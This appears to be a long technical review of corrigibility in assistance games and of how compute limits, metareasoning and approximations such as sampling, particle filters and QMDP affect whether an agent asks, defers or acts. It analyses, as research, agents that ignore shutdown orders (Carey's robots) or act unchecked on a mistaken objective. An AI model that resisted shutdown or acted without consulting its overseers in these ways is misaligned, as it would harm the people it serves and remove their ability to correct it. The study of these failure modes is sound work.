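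*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Russell agrees that an AI with nothing left to learn could maximise the mean, but says that until then it will act cautiously and ask permission. He thinks the argument works only if the designers gave the AI a prior that rules out what people really want. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop investigating long before it is certain, when more information is no longer worth the resources needed to get it. He expects the mean at that point to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write down.

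The danger of an AI resisting shutdown depends largely on whether it is right that shutdown would be bad for people. If the true function is one of the three candidates and the AI identifies it reliably, resisting gets people 100 instead of 60, so in the model they have no reason to regret it. If the AI has misread the evidence, a more capable AI should make that mistake less often. The dangerous case is when the true function was never among the candidates. The AI then settles on a wrong function, and greater capability doesn't help, because by its own standards it has made no mistake. On this reading, fully updated deference is mostly a problem of bad priors.

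That reply seems correct, but it concedes that objective uncertainty is a safeguard only while the AI is still learning. People wanted corrigibility in case the AI learned the wrong values, and the safeguard is gone once the AI has finished learning and got them wrong. Designers therefore still need a learning procedure that eventually gets the values right. They might reasonably hope that the AI won't finish learning for a long time, or that research on human preferences will keep pace with AI, and uncertainty could be very useful in the meantime.

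*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game can know the human's private information and still shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. The result requires that the agent control its own shutdown and know everything the human has observed, and that the human never ask for a shutdown she doesn't need. The agent stops because it has worked out that stopping is better for her, so the guarantee depends on how accurately it knows what she wants.

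### Confidently wrong agents

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the original name for assistance games), Carey (2017) shows what happens when that knowledge is faulty. In his main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and gives an order, which the robot is free to ignore.

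There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. Both possible values, 2 and 54, are greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, or 2.5 averaged over all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so she would do better not to use the robot.

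The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ. It correctly assigns each value a 50% probability and updates properly on her orders, but no order could change its best action. It passes the test for dropping uncertainty because the test uses the robot's own reward function, which is wrong. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 makes no difference because the robot expects at least 2 from carrying on.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then shutting down any robot that disobeys. This fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down with as much as it would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts the button if avoiding it carries a small penalty, but avoids it if doing so brings a small benefit.

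Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same failure. Suppose the robot has the right formula but assigns θ = 1 zero probability, and values the risky action at 2. Carey's robots assume that people occasionally give a random order, less than 1% of the time, so this robot will treat any order to take the safe action as a mistake, however often the human repeats it. If the robot had given θ = 1 a probability of just 1%, and assumed random orders 1% of the time, a single order to take the safe action would have raised the probability of θ = 1 to about 67%, and the robot would have obeyed.

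A mistaken model of the human can be harder to detect. Carey considers a safeguard in which the robot first obeys every order and checks how well it can predict them. If it predicts badly, it defers from then on. But suppose the robot can't tell two of the human's actions apart, one good and one bad. It sees her do the same thing every time, so it predicts her perfectly and passes the check, then does the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore shutdown orders.

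In the discussion below *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a commenter argues that human mistakes do little harm if the robot knows exactly how people make them, and that the problem in the fully updated case comes from an incorrect model of people or an incorrect prior. One reply is that a perfect model would require simulating human minds. Carey reaches a similar conclusion about priors. To be safe in this way, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to approximate, and each approximation could leave out something that matters.

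### Losing uncertainty to evidence or to cost

If an agent's prior and its model of the human are both right, its confidence is calibrated, so it will be wrong in about 1% of the cases where evidence makes it 99% sure of an objective. Carey's robots show how much this calibration depends on the prior and the model being right.

An agent that drops possibilities to save memory has no such protection, even when its prior and model are perfect. One example is the robot that gives 0.3 a probability of 60% and 0.8 a probability of 40%. If it deletes 0.8 to save memory, it becomes certain of 0.3 without having learned anything about the person, and it will be wrong 40% of the time.

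Unlikely objectives are the obvious ones to delete first. Deleting them is sometimes harmless because they favor the same actions as the rest, but it can also change whether an agent obeys when a person objects. In Carey's game, a robot that gives θ = 1 a probability of 1% values the risky action at 1.48 and takes it, as would a robot that had deleted that possibility. But if the human orders the safe action, only the robot that kept the 1% obeys.

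The agent has to apply the test before it deletes any objectives. Once only one is left, no observation can change which objective the agent pursues, so the test will always favour deletion. Applying it beforehand means working out what people might still say and how each answer would change the best action, which takes some of the computation the agent was trying to save.

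## Weighing the cost of thinking about the objective

An agent that keeps several possible objectives has to update their probabilities as evidence comes in and then plan using them. Complexity theorists have studied both tasks, and neither has a fast method that works in every case.

### The price of a correct belief

A Bayesian network represents a probability distribution as a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. In an assistant's network, some variables might stand for what a person wants and others for what she has said and done. The assistant updates by calculating the probabilities of the unseen variables from the values of the seen ones.

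Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact updating in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode any logic puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. A fast general method for updating would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

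Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) that guaranteeing an approximation within a fixed margin of the true probability is also NP-hard. Randomised methods face the same difficulty unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Neth concludes that real AI agents will at best approximate Bayes' rule.

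Planning is even harder. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that an agent that always sees its whole situation can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If part of the situation is hidden, as the objective is in an assistance game, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. They also showed that even unlimited computation before deployment probably wouldn't let a developer produce an efficient program for acting optimally. When the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan exceeds a given chance of success. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, unless certain complexity classes are equal,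 no fast algorithm can even guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best.

These worst-case results show that some networks and planning problems are too hard for any fast method, but not whether a particular assistant will ever face one. The office-supplies robot has a single unknown number, θ, and could update the probabilities of a thousand possible values in an instant.

Huggins describes a later algorithm by Dagum and Luby that approximates probabilities quickly as long as no conditional probability in the network is extreme. Hard logic puzzles need variables that almost determine one another, and moderate randomness prevents that. By this measure, a person who chooses a little unpredictably may be easier to model than one who always picks her favourite option. Another easy case comes from work on how people infer each other's goals. When someone may be pursuing many goals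 at once, finding the most probable combination is hard in general, but it becomes tractable if that combination has a high probability. Inference can therefore take little computation when the answer is clear, and an agent short of computation will have the most trouble when several objectives remain plausible.

The hardness results also don't predict whether an agent that can't finish an update will be too sure of its objective or not sure enough.

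### What a piece of thinking is worth

Suppose an agent is considering a plan that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, depending on which of two objectives she has. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the agent knew the objective, it would carry out the plan only when it was good, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Thinking that settles the question is therefore worth up to 5. (A perfectly rational human with an off switch would add the same 5.)

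Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this kind of calculation in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. In its simplest form, the value of computation for a piece of thinking c, given the agent's current belief b, is

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

V(b) is the expected value of the best action under belief b, and b′ is the belief the agent will have after the computation. The agent doesn't know in advance what b′ will be, so it averages V(b′) over the possibilities. For the plan above, V(b) is 4, and a computation that settles the objective raises it to 9 on average. If the computation uses resources worth 2, its net value is 3.

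A compute-bounded agent learns something new from a long calculation, much as it would from an experiment. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the calculation, because it would already know every consequence of its evidence.

Thinking seldom settles a question completely. Suppose a check gives the right verdict on the plan 80% of the time. If the agent acts after a favourable verdict and stops after a warning, it can expect 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 6.2, so the check adds 2.2 before subtracting for the computation it uses. A check that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing by itself, because the agent should carry out the plan even after a warning. One warning raises the chance of harm only from one in ten to one in seven, and the plan is worth carrying out unless that chance exceeds one in six.

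Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the whole course of an agent's thinking as a decision problem, which they call the metalevel decision problem. At each step the agent can run another computation, which costs c, or stop and take the action that looks best. If it stops after N computations with belief b_N, the value of its thinking policy is

E[V(b_N) − cN]

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) state that an agent facing this problem should stop computing when no computation has a positive value. Their definition of value is broader than the formula above because it includes the benefit and cost of later computations the agent would choose to run.

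Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. For our plan, that limit is 50 when c is 0.1 and 5 when c is 1.

The limit holds only on average. In one example, an agent compares an action that succeeds half the time with another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. Simulated successes and failures cancel out, so after equal numbers of each, the agent is as uncertain as when it started and has the same reason to continue. It will eventually stop, but on rare occasions it will have used more computation than the decision was worth. Continuing isn't irrational, because the agent can't recover the computation it has already used.

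### Choosing when to stop

An anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever the agent stops it, and a better one the longer it runs. In the late 1980s, researchers including Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy began describing these algorithms with performance profiles, which give the expected quality of the answer as a function of running time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problem of controlling systems that combine several anytime algorithms.

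Suppose an anytime algorithm has a 50% chance of determining the person's objective in each minute, and that failure reveals nothing about the objective. The first minute is worth 2.5, the second 1.25, the third 0.625 and the fourth about 0.31. The agent should run the algorithm for up to three minutes if each minute reduces the payoff by 0.5, and shouldn't start if each minute reduces it by 3. An agent that runs out of time before the algorithm succeeds still gives the harmful objective a probability of 0.1.

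Measuring a performance profile often means solving more than a thousand practice problems to completion, according to Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*. Their method instead predicts an algorithm's progress on the current problem from its progress so far. They compare two stopping rules that use these predictions. A one-step rule stops when the next moment of computing isn't worth the time, and a longer-sighted rule stops when stopping later would be no better than stopping now. On route-planning problems with 50 to 90 cities, the one-step rule lost between 14% and 37% of the achievable utility, while the longer-sighted rule lost less than 2%.

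The one-step rule works well when returns diminish steadily, as in the example with the 50% chance. It fails when an algorithm improves in jumps. Suppose another algorithm needs three minutes of preparation and then settles the objective in the fourth. If each minute costs 0.5, running it is worth 9 − 2 = 7. An agent using the one-step rule considers only the first minute, which costs 0.5 and brings no benefit, so it goes ahead with the plan worth 4.

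### When two facts matter only together

The failure is clearest when no single fact is useful. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book two travellers into a shared room, which is worth +10 if both get up early or both sleep late, and −10 if their habits differ. Each traveller is equally likely to have either habit, so booking is worth 0 on average. If the assistant works out one traveller's habits, the chance that the two agree is still one half, so booking is still worth 0. If it works out both, it can skip the booking when their habits differ, which raises the average value to 5.

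If learning each fact subtracts 1 from the payoff, learning both gives a net gain of 3. Under a one-step rule, learning either fact has a value of −1, so the agent learns neither. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) makes the general point that a computation's value depends partly on the later computations it makes possible. Looking two steps ahead solves this case, but a two-step rule would fail if a plan depended in the same way on three facts.

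Changing the payoffs to +11 and −9 makes the mistake more dangerous. Booking is now worth 1 on average, so the one-step assistant books without learning either fact, even though learning both would raise the average to 5.5.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends more computation, the best policy also continues. But the rule sometimes stops too early, as it does with the 60% check on the +10/−50 plan. Two independent warnings raise the chance of harm to one in five, which is enough to make the agent drop the plan. Being able to drop it in that case is worth 0.36 on average. If each check costs 0.1 and the agent runs the second only after a first warning, the average cost is about 0.14. Checking is therefore worthwhile, but an agent using the one-step rule carries out the plan without checking.

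How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* calls the one-step assumption "untenable in general", yet their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Callaway and colleagues tested a learned rule that estimates the value of a computation from its one-step value, the value of perfect information and the cost. On a task that required guessing which of two outcomes was more likely, the learned rule scored about 20% higher on average than the one-step rule, and never more than about 5% below the best possible policy. As the cost of computation rose, the true value of computing moved towards the one-step estimate, because an agent that can take only one step loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

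### Acting, thinking or asking

If the agent can ask the person about the objective as well as think about it, limited computation may make it more likely to defer. Suppose that either thinking or asking would completely settle the objective for the +10/−50 plan. Each is then worth 9 minus its cost, compared with 4 for acting at once.

| Cost of thinking | Cost of asking | Act now | Think first | Ask first | Best choice |
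|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Think |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Ask |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Ask |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | Think |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Act |

When asking costs 3, raising the cost of thinking from 2 to 6 makes the agent consult the person instead of relying on its own reasoning. When asking costs 6, the same increase makes it act unchecked. Scarce computation therefore favours acting without permission only when the overseer is slow or expensive to reach.

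The comparison may understate the case for asking, because thinking can only reveal what the agent's evidence already implies. If the person has never done or said anything that bears on the choice, more computation won't reveal what she wants. Occasional wrong answers reduce the advantage of asking only slightly. With a question that costs 1, asking is still better than acting unless she answers wrongly more than about 29% of the time.

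Waiting for a person's answer may waste little time in one decision, but the waste can grow when many agents share that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* includes a case study in which agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, handle purchases and the human is available only some of the time. Each agent has to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver within a limit the buyer hasn't stated. It can search six documents for the limit, ask about it, or extract quotes and calculate costs, which it has to do anyway. Waiting for a reply wastes less time if the agent has useful work like this to do, and more if other agents' questions are also in the queue. The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the outcome of a person's task depended on when the person was interrupted.

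Agents can also save the person's attention by skipping questions whose answers wouldn't change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this by turning each task into an optimisation problem, so that a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Some of these facts make no difference, so the researchers can see whether an agent wastes questions on them. *Value of Information* tests a rule for choosing questions in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 utility points where the penalty for asking was high.

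The table covers only a single decision, which is one limit on how far it can reassure anyone. If the same question about the person's objective will come up twice, and asking the overseer once reduces the total value by 6, asking is worth 18 − 6 = 12 over both decisions. Acting blindly both times is worth 8, so asking is worthwhile even with that large a reduction. But if the agent would see the harm after acting once, it could use the first attempt as an experiment. That is worth 4 + 9 = 13, so the agent again acts without asking, at a 10% risk of a loss of 50 to the person.

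The more serious objection is that the agent computes the table from its own belief, just as it does its tolerance for human error. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting looks worth 9.4 and knowing the objective looks worth 9.9, so it won't give up 1 to ask a question that seems to gain it at most 0.5. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which studies language-model agents that give up some reward to explore, likewise concludes that calibrated starting probabilities are key to good decisions. Limited computation can therefore encourage asking, because thinking uses up scarce computation, and discourage it, because it narrows the belief the agent uses to decide whether to ask.

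### Deciding how much to think

Calculating the value of thinking also takes computation. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) points out that the resources an agent uses to plan its reasoning are no longer available for solving the problem, so the agent has to divide its resources between the two.

Making that division well can itself be intractable. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that has five hours to improve the delivery routes of three fleets of trucks. Its best choice is to spend three hours on one fleet and two on another, saving 2.5. If it had six hours, it should spend them all on the third fleet, saving 4. Even if the company knows exactly how much each hour would save, finding the best division of time is NP-complete in general, though it becomes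 easy if returns always diminish.

Uncertainty about what thinking will reveal also makes it harder to decide what to think about. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites and has time to test only two. It should test for silver first, then test for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option needs only one test. They also consider an agent that has a limited number of tests to find out which of several possible states the world is in. Choosing those tests well is PSPACE-hard, and an agent trying to identify its objective faces a similar problem.

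*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that deciding when to plan and when to act is at most polynomially harder than planning itself. This looks more encouraging, but the decision can still take appreciably longer than solving the original problem. The agent then also needs to decide how much time to spend on that decision, which leads to an infinite regress of reasoning about reasoning.

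Practical systems end the regress by using a rule that takes little computation at some level, without checking whether it is the best one. Lin's program assumes at every step that it will do no more computation after that step, and it performs well because it repeats the calculation as it goes. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) proves that dividing a robot's planning time under a deadline is NP-hard, then presents a shortcut that did almost as well as a much slower tree search while using negligible computation. As with Bayesian updating, the problem is hard in the worst case, but the shortcut worked well on the problems the robot actually faced.

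Whether the agent defers then depends largely on which low-compute rule it follows when it has no time to compare its options. With the +10/−50 plan and a question that lowers the payoff by 1, a rule of going ahead with the best plan so far yields 4 on average, while a rule of proposing that plan and waiting yields 8.

### Training language models to ration thought

Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, so the number of tokens (short pieces of text) they write is a rough measure of how much they think. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train models to write fewer. Their reward for a chain of reasoning z, on a question x with correct answer y, was

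log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, with and without the reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps, and γ, set to 0.1, is the penalty for each token.

For each training question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept those that scored above that question's average, trained the model on them and repeated the process five times. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that rewards correct answers but doesn't penalize length.

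| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Step-by-step prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Step-by-step prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The trained models also adjusted their effort to the question. The smaller model wrote up to 50% less on questions it could already answer without reasoning than on the others.

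These are small models by current standards, and later work studies models that reason at much greater length. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave models several problems and a single strict token budget to share among them. It trained the models to predict how much reasoning each problem would need and to skip those not worth attempting, which raised mathematics scores by up to 417% over the strongest comparable method. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models already carry information about when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. Other work treats the control of reasoning as a separate task. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly chose what to work on next beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four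 benchmarks and three frontier models. Part of its advantage came from using more of its token budget, so better metareasoning doesn't always mean less thinking.

The training reward that De Sabbata and colleagues used requires a known correct answer, and there may be none on record for a question about what a particular person wants. *Settle* (2026) avoids this requirement by training a model to stop once its own answer no longer changes, whether or not the answer is right. That saves computation on a finished problem, but an answer about someone's wishes can also stay the same because the model never considered the alternatives.

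Another difficulty is that the value of a computation is an average over possibilities the agent already has in mind, so it leaves out the benefit of discovering a new one. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a learner that can accept a penalty to change which family of hypotheses it can use, where the benefit of the change builds up over all its remaining decisions.

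Models may also misjudge how much compute thinking takes or how much is at stake. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that people give up on some hard problems quickly, while models keep going. One possible explanation it raises is that training rewards features of long answers even when the extra length no longer improves accuracy. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Fan et al., 2026) reports that reasoning models dividing a shared token budget respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. If the same is true of questions about objectives, a model would give the +10/−50 plan little more thought than a plan worth +10 or −5 with the same probabilities, although settling the objective is worth 5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

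## Identifying what each approximation throws away

An agent that lacks the compute to update and plan with its full distribution over objectives has to use a smaller approximation. There are many ways to make one, and some leave the agent with no reason to ask about its objectives.

The plan from the last section, worth +10 to a person with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, is a convenient test. As before, acting is worth 4 on average, dropping the plan is worth 0, and asking is worth 8 if a question lowers the payoff by 1 and the person always answers correctly. If p is the probability of the harmful objective, acting is worth 10 − 60p and asking is worth 9 − 10p, so asking is best whenever p is between 2% and 90%. Because this range is so wide, a shrunken belief can be badly wrong about p and still lead the agent to ask, unless it leaves out the harmful objective altogether.

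### Keeping one objective

An agent that keeps only the mean stores a single value for the plan, 4. It expects the person to approve, so it values asking at 3, less than the plan's 4, and acts without asking. An earlier section showed that the mean is enough for an agent that can learn nothing more, but this agent could have learned something by asking, and it loses 4 because it didn't.

Keeping only the most probable objective often takes less computation, because a search can sometimes find it without averaging over the rest. The agent then values the plan at 10 and acts. It does no worse here than the agent that keeps the mean, but it has also discarded the size of the possible harm. If that harm were −100 instead of −50, the mean would fall to −1 and the agent using it would drop the plan, while the agent with only the most probable objective would still value the plan at 10 and carry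 it out. Neither would ask, although asking would still be worth 8.

Engineers who build robots to help people often add a safeguard to this method, so that the robot predicts the person's goal but helps only once its confidence passes a threshold. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested such a system on a robot arm that people steered with a joystick to pick up bites of food. The robot took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold, and it helped for only 31% of the time. Here the most-probable-goal method helped too little, because the robot still tracked how likely it was to be wrong. A threshold of 95% would likewise stop an agent from carrying out our plan unasked. But a confidence threshold ignores the stakes. If the harmful objective had a probability of 4%, the agent would pass the threshold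 and act, even though asking would still gain 1.

### Deciding from a few samples

An agent can sample a few objectives from its posterior instead of storing a summary, then choose the action that does best on average across the samples. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many samples an agent should draw when each one takes time.

Their basic model is a choice between two actions, one of which is right. The posterior gives the better-looking action a probability p of being right, so an ideal agent picks it and is right with probability p. A sampling agent draws k possible states of the world and picks the action that is right in most of them. If q is the probability that this majority favours the better-looking action, the agent is right with probability

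qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Samples hardly help when p is near one half, because even the ideal agent is nearly guessing. Extra samples help most when p is around 0.7 and add little when p is near 1, because the first sample almost always gives the answer. If every value of p is equally likely, an agent that guesses is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to 67%, three samples to 70%, and the full posterior to 75%.

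The best number of samples then depends on how long a sample takes compared with an action. Suppose an action takes five seconds and a sample takes one, and the agent gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In an hour, one sample per decision allows 600 decisions and a net gain of 200, while three samples allow 450 decisions and a net gain of 180. If a sample takes a tenth of a second, the best number rises to about seven. Vul and colleagues found that with these payoffs one sample is best whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the best number averages one or fewer as long as an action takes no more than 25 times as long as a sample, and when the two take equally long, the agent should guess without sampling.

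The result holds under several changes to the model. Agents that stop sampling once the evidence is lopsided draw about as many samples as agents that fix the number in advance. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times, though the best number reaches 75 when sampling is very fast. For choices along a scale, such as where to aim, many samples are worthwhile only when the target is neither too easy nor too hard to hit.

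The model also explains why people's answers can be close to Bayesian on average but not individually. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, more than 100 participants learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. Their average answers closely matched a Bayesian model that weighed every possible sorting rule, but each participant seemed to use only one or a few rules. A rule's popularity tracked its posterior probability. People's guesses about everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, show the same pattern. The median guess is close to the Bayesian answer, and the spread of guesses across people resembles the posterior.

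Vul and colleagues expected people to draw more samples when more was at stake. They took 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly predicted one of two outcomes, and estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the more likely one. The estimate rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81), but the studies also differed in other ways. The prediction also requires an assumption missing from the basic model, that one decision matters more than the others the agent could spend its time on. If every payoff is ten times as large, the time a sample takes is also worth ten times as much, so the best number of samples doesn't change.

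### Why a few samples are not enough for asking

A few samples are enough in this model because the agent only has to pick an action. If the only options for our plan are to act on it or drop it, an agent that draws one sample acts 90% of the time and averages 3.6, close to the best possible 4. With ten samples it averages only 2.9, because two harmful draws are enough to make it drop a plan it should carry out.

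Adding the option to ask reverses this. An agent with one sample is always certain of its objective, so it never asks and still averages 3.6. An agent with two samples asks whenever they disagree, which happens 18% of the time. Asking raises its average to 4.7, so it does better than an agent that uses the exact mean. With ten samples, the agent asks about 65% of the time and averages 6.6.

In the other 35% of cases, all ten samples are harmless, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. The agent then gives the harmful objective zero probability and acts. To have a 90% chance of including an objective at least once, the agent needs about 22 samples if the objective's probability is 10%, about 230 if it is 1%, and about 2,300 if it is 0.1%.

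Rare objectives can matter as much as common ones. A 1% chance of losing 500 reduces the plan's average value by as much as a 10% chance of losing 50, but an agent that draws ten samples misses the 1% objective 90% of the time. It overestimates the danger in the remaining cases, so the sampled probability is right on average, but this doesn't help a person whose assistant missed the objective.

Vul and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of Russian roulette. A player who imagines only one outcome has a five in six chance of not considering the bullet. They suggest drawing high-stakes possibilities more often, for example by weighting each by the variance of its available payoffs. For our plan, this raises the harmful objective's share of the draws from 10% to 74%. The agent then has to give each harmful draw less weight, or it will greatly overestimate the danger. With that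 correction, ten samples average 7.6, about as good as 22 ordinary ones. But the agent has to know where the stakes are high before it samples, and finding that out may take much of the computation that sampling was meant to save.

### Thompson sampling

An agent that acts on one sample can still learn, provided that it keeps its posterior and draws a new sample for each decision. William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe the steps:

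1. Draw one hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result and update the posterior.
4. Start again with a fresh draw.

In one of their examples, an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each and expects them to succeed 60% and 40% of the time. It has barely tried a third, which it also expects to succeed 40% of the time. An agent that uses only these expected success rates will almost certainly choose the first action forever. Thompson sampling chooses the first 82% of the time, the second almost never and the third 18% of the time, which is the probability that the third is the best. Each try of the third action reduces the agent's uncertainty about it, so the agent experiments less as it learns.

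The agent using means can also get stuck on a bad choice. Suppose three actions succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the agent starts by expecting 50% from each. If it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice, the agent will keep choosing that action, because its estimate for it settles around 70% while the other two stay at 50%.

Thompson sampling reduces planning because the agent plans for only one objective at a time, but the agent still has to keep the posterior in memory between decisions. If our plan comes up twice and the agent can see the result, Thompson sampling averages about 12.1 over the two occasions. An agent that draws one sample, reuses it and ignores the result averages 7.2.

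Thompson sampling never asks, even though asking once would be worth 17. Asking is not the best action under either of the objectives the agent might draw, because a question only lowers the payoff if the agent already knows which objective is right. The agent instead learns by carrying out the plan, and about one time in ten the person loses 50. This is a poor way to find out whether someone objects to something irreversible, though it may be acceptable for choosing which advertisement to show.

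People do something between drawing a fresh sample each time and reusing an old one. Vul and colleagues report that a person's two guesses of the same quantity differ more when more time passes between them, and when the person has lower working memory capacity. Forgetting the first sample seems to force a new draw. An agent that still has the posterior to draw from could therefore be less committed to any one objective if it remembers less of its own earlier guesses.

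### Small sets of hypotheses

When the posterior is too large to store, an agent can keep a small set of hypotheses and update only those. A particle filter does this with a fixed number of hypotheses, called particles. The agent weights each particle by how well it predicts new evidence, then resamples, which copies successful particles and removes unsuccessful ones. Some versions add rejuvenation steps that generate new hypotheses. The research summary *Resource-rational models of belief revision* uses particle filters to model people who consider only a few hypotheses at once and take only a few rejuvenation steps.

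With ten particles drawn at random, the agent misses our plan's harmful objective 35% of the time, just as with ten samples. But it keeps the same particles for later decisions, so one unlucky draw affects all of those decisions.

Resampling can also remove an objective that the set did include. If one of ten particles is harmful and the agent resamples at random with equal weights, it has a 35% chance of losing that particle, even without new evidence. If it keeps resampling, all ten particles will eventually be copies of one objective. This is collapse in the strict sense, because nothing the agent observed justified it. Practical filters reduce the problem by resampling only when the weights become very uneven, or by spacing the draws so that a particle with an average weight always survives.

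With only two objectives, the agent could avoid all this by storing each once, with its probability. Real assistants face too many objectives for that, so it matters which ones they keep. Suppose the harmless 90% consists of 90 variants with a probability of 1% each, and the harmful 10% consists of 100 variants with 0.1% each. An agent that stores the 90 most probable objectives will store no harmful ones, so it will always act without asking. Ten random draws from the full distribution would include at least one harmful objective 65% of the time. Keeping the most probable objectives is therefore worse for deference than drawing them at random when the dangerous ones are individually unlikely.

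### Planning as if the answer will arrive

The methods so far shrink the belief. QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, keeps the whole belief and simplifies the planning. For each possible goal g, the agent works out Q_g(a), the value of taking action a now and then acting perfectly for that goal. It averages these values using its belief b:

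Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(a)

This is much easier than planning under uncertainty, because the agent solves one ordinary problem per goal. But the agent can act perfectly for a goal only if it knows which goal it has, so the formula assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, whatever the agent does.

For our plan, QMDP correctly values acting at 4 and asking at 8, but it values waiting one step at 9 because it assumes the objective will be known by then. So the agent waits. If nobody tells it the objective, the calculation comes out the same at the next step and the agent keeps waiting, even though asking would lower the payoff by only 1. It asks only if waiting lowers the payoff by more than asking does, or if it can't wait. Like the inaction of the idle Minecraft assistant, this waiting isn't deference. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling,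 Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes exact planning, which avoids the mistake by evaluating a question like any other action, according to what the answer would change.

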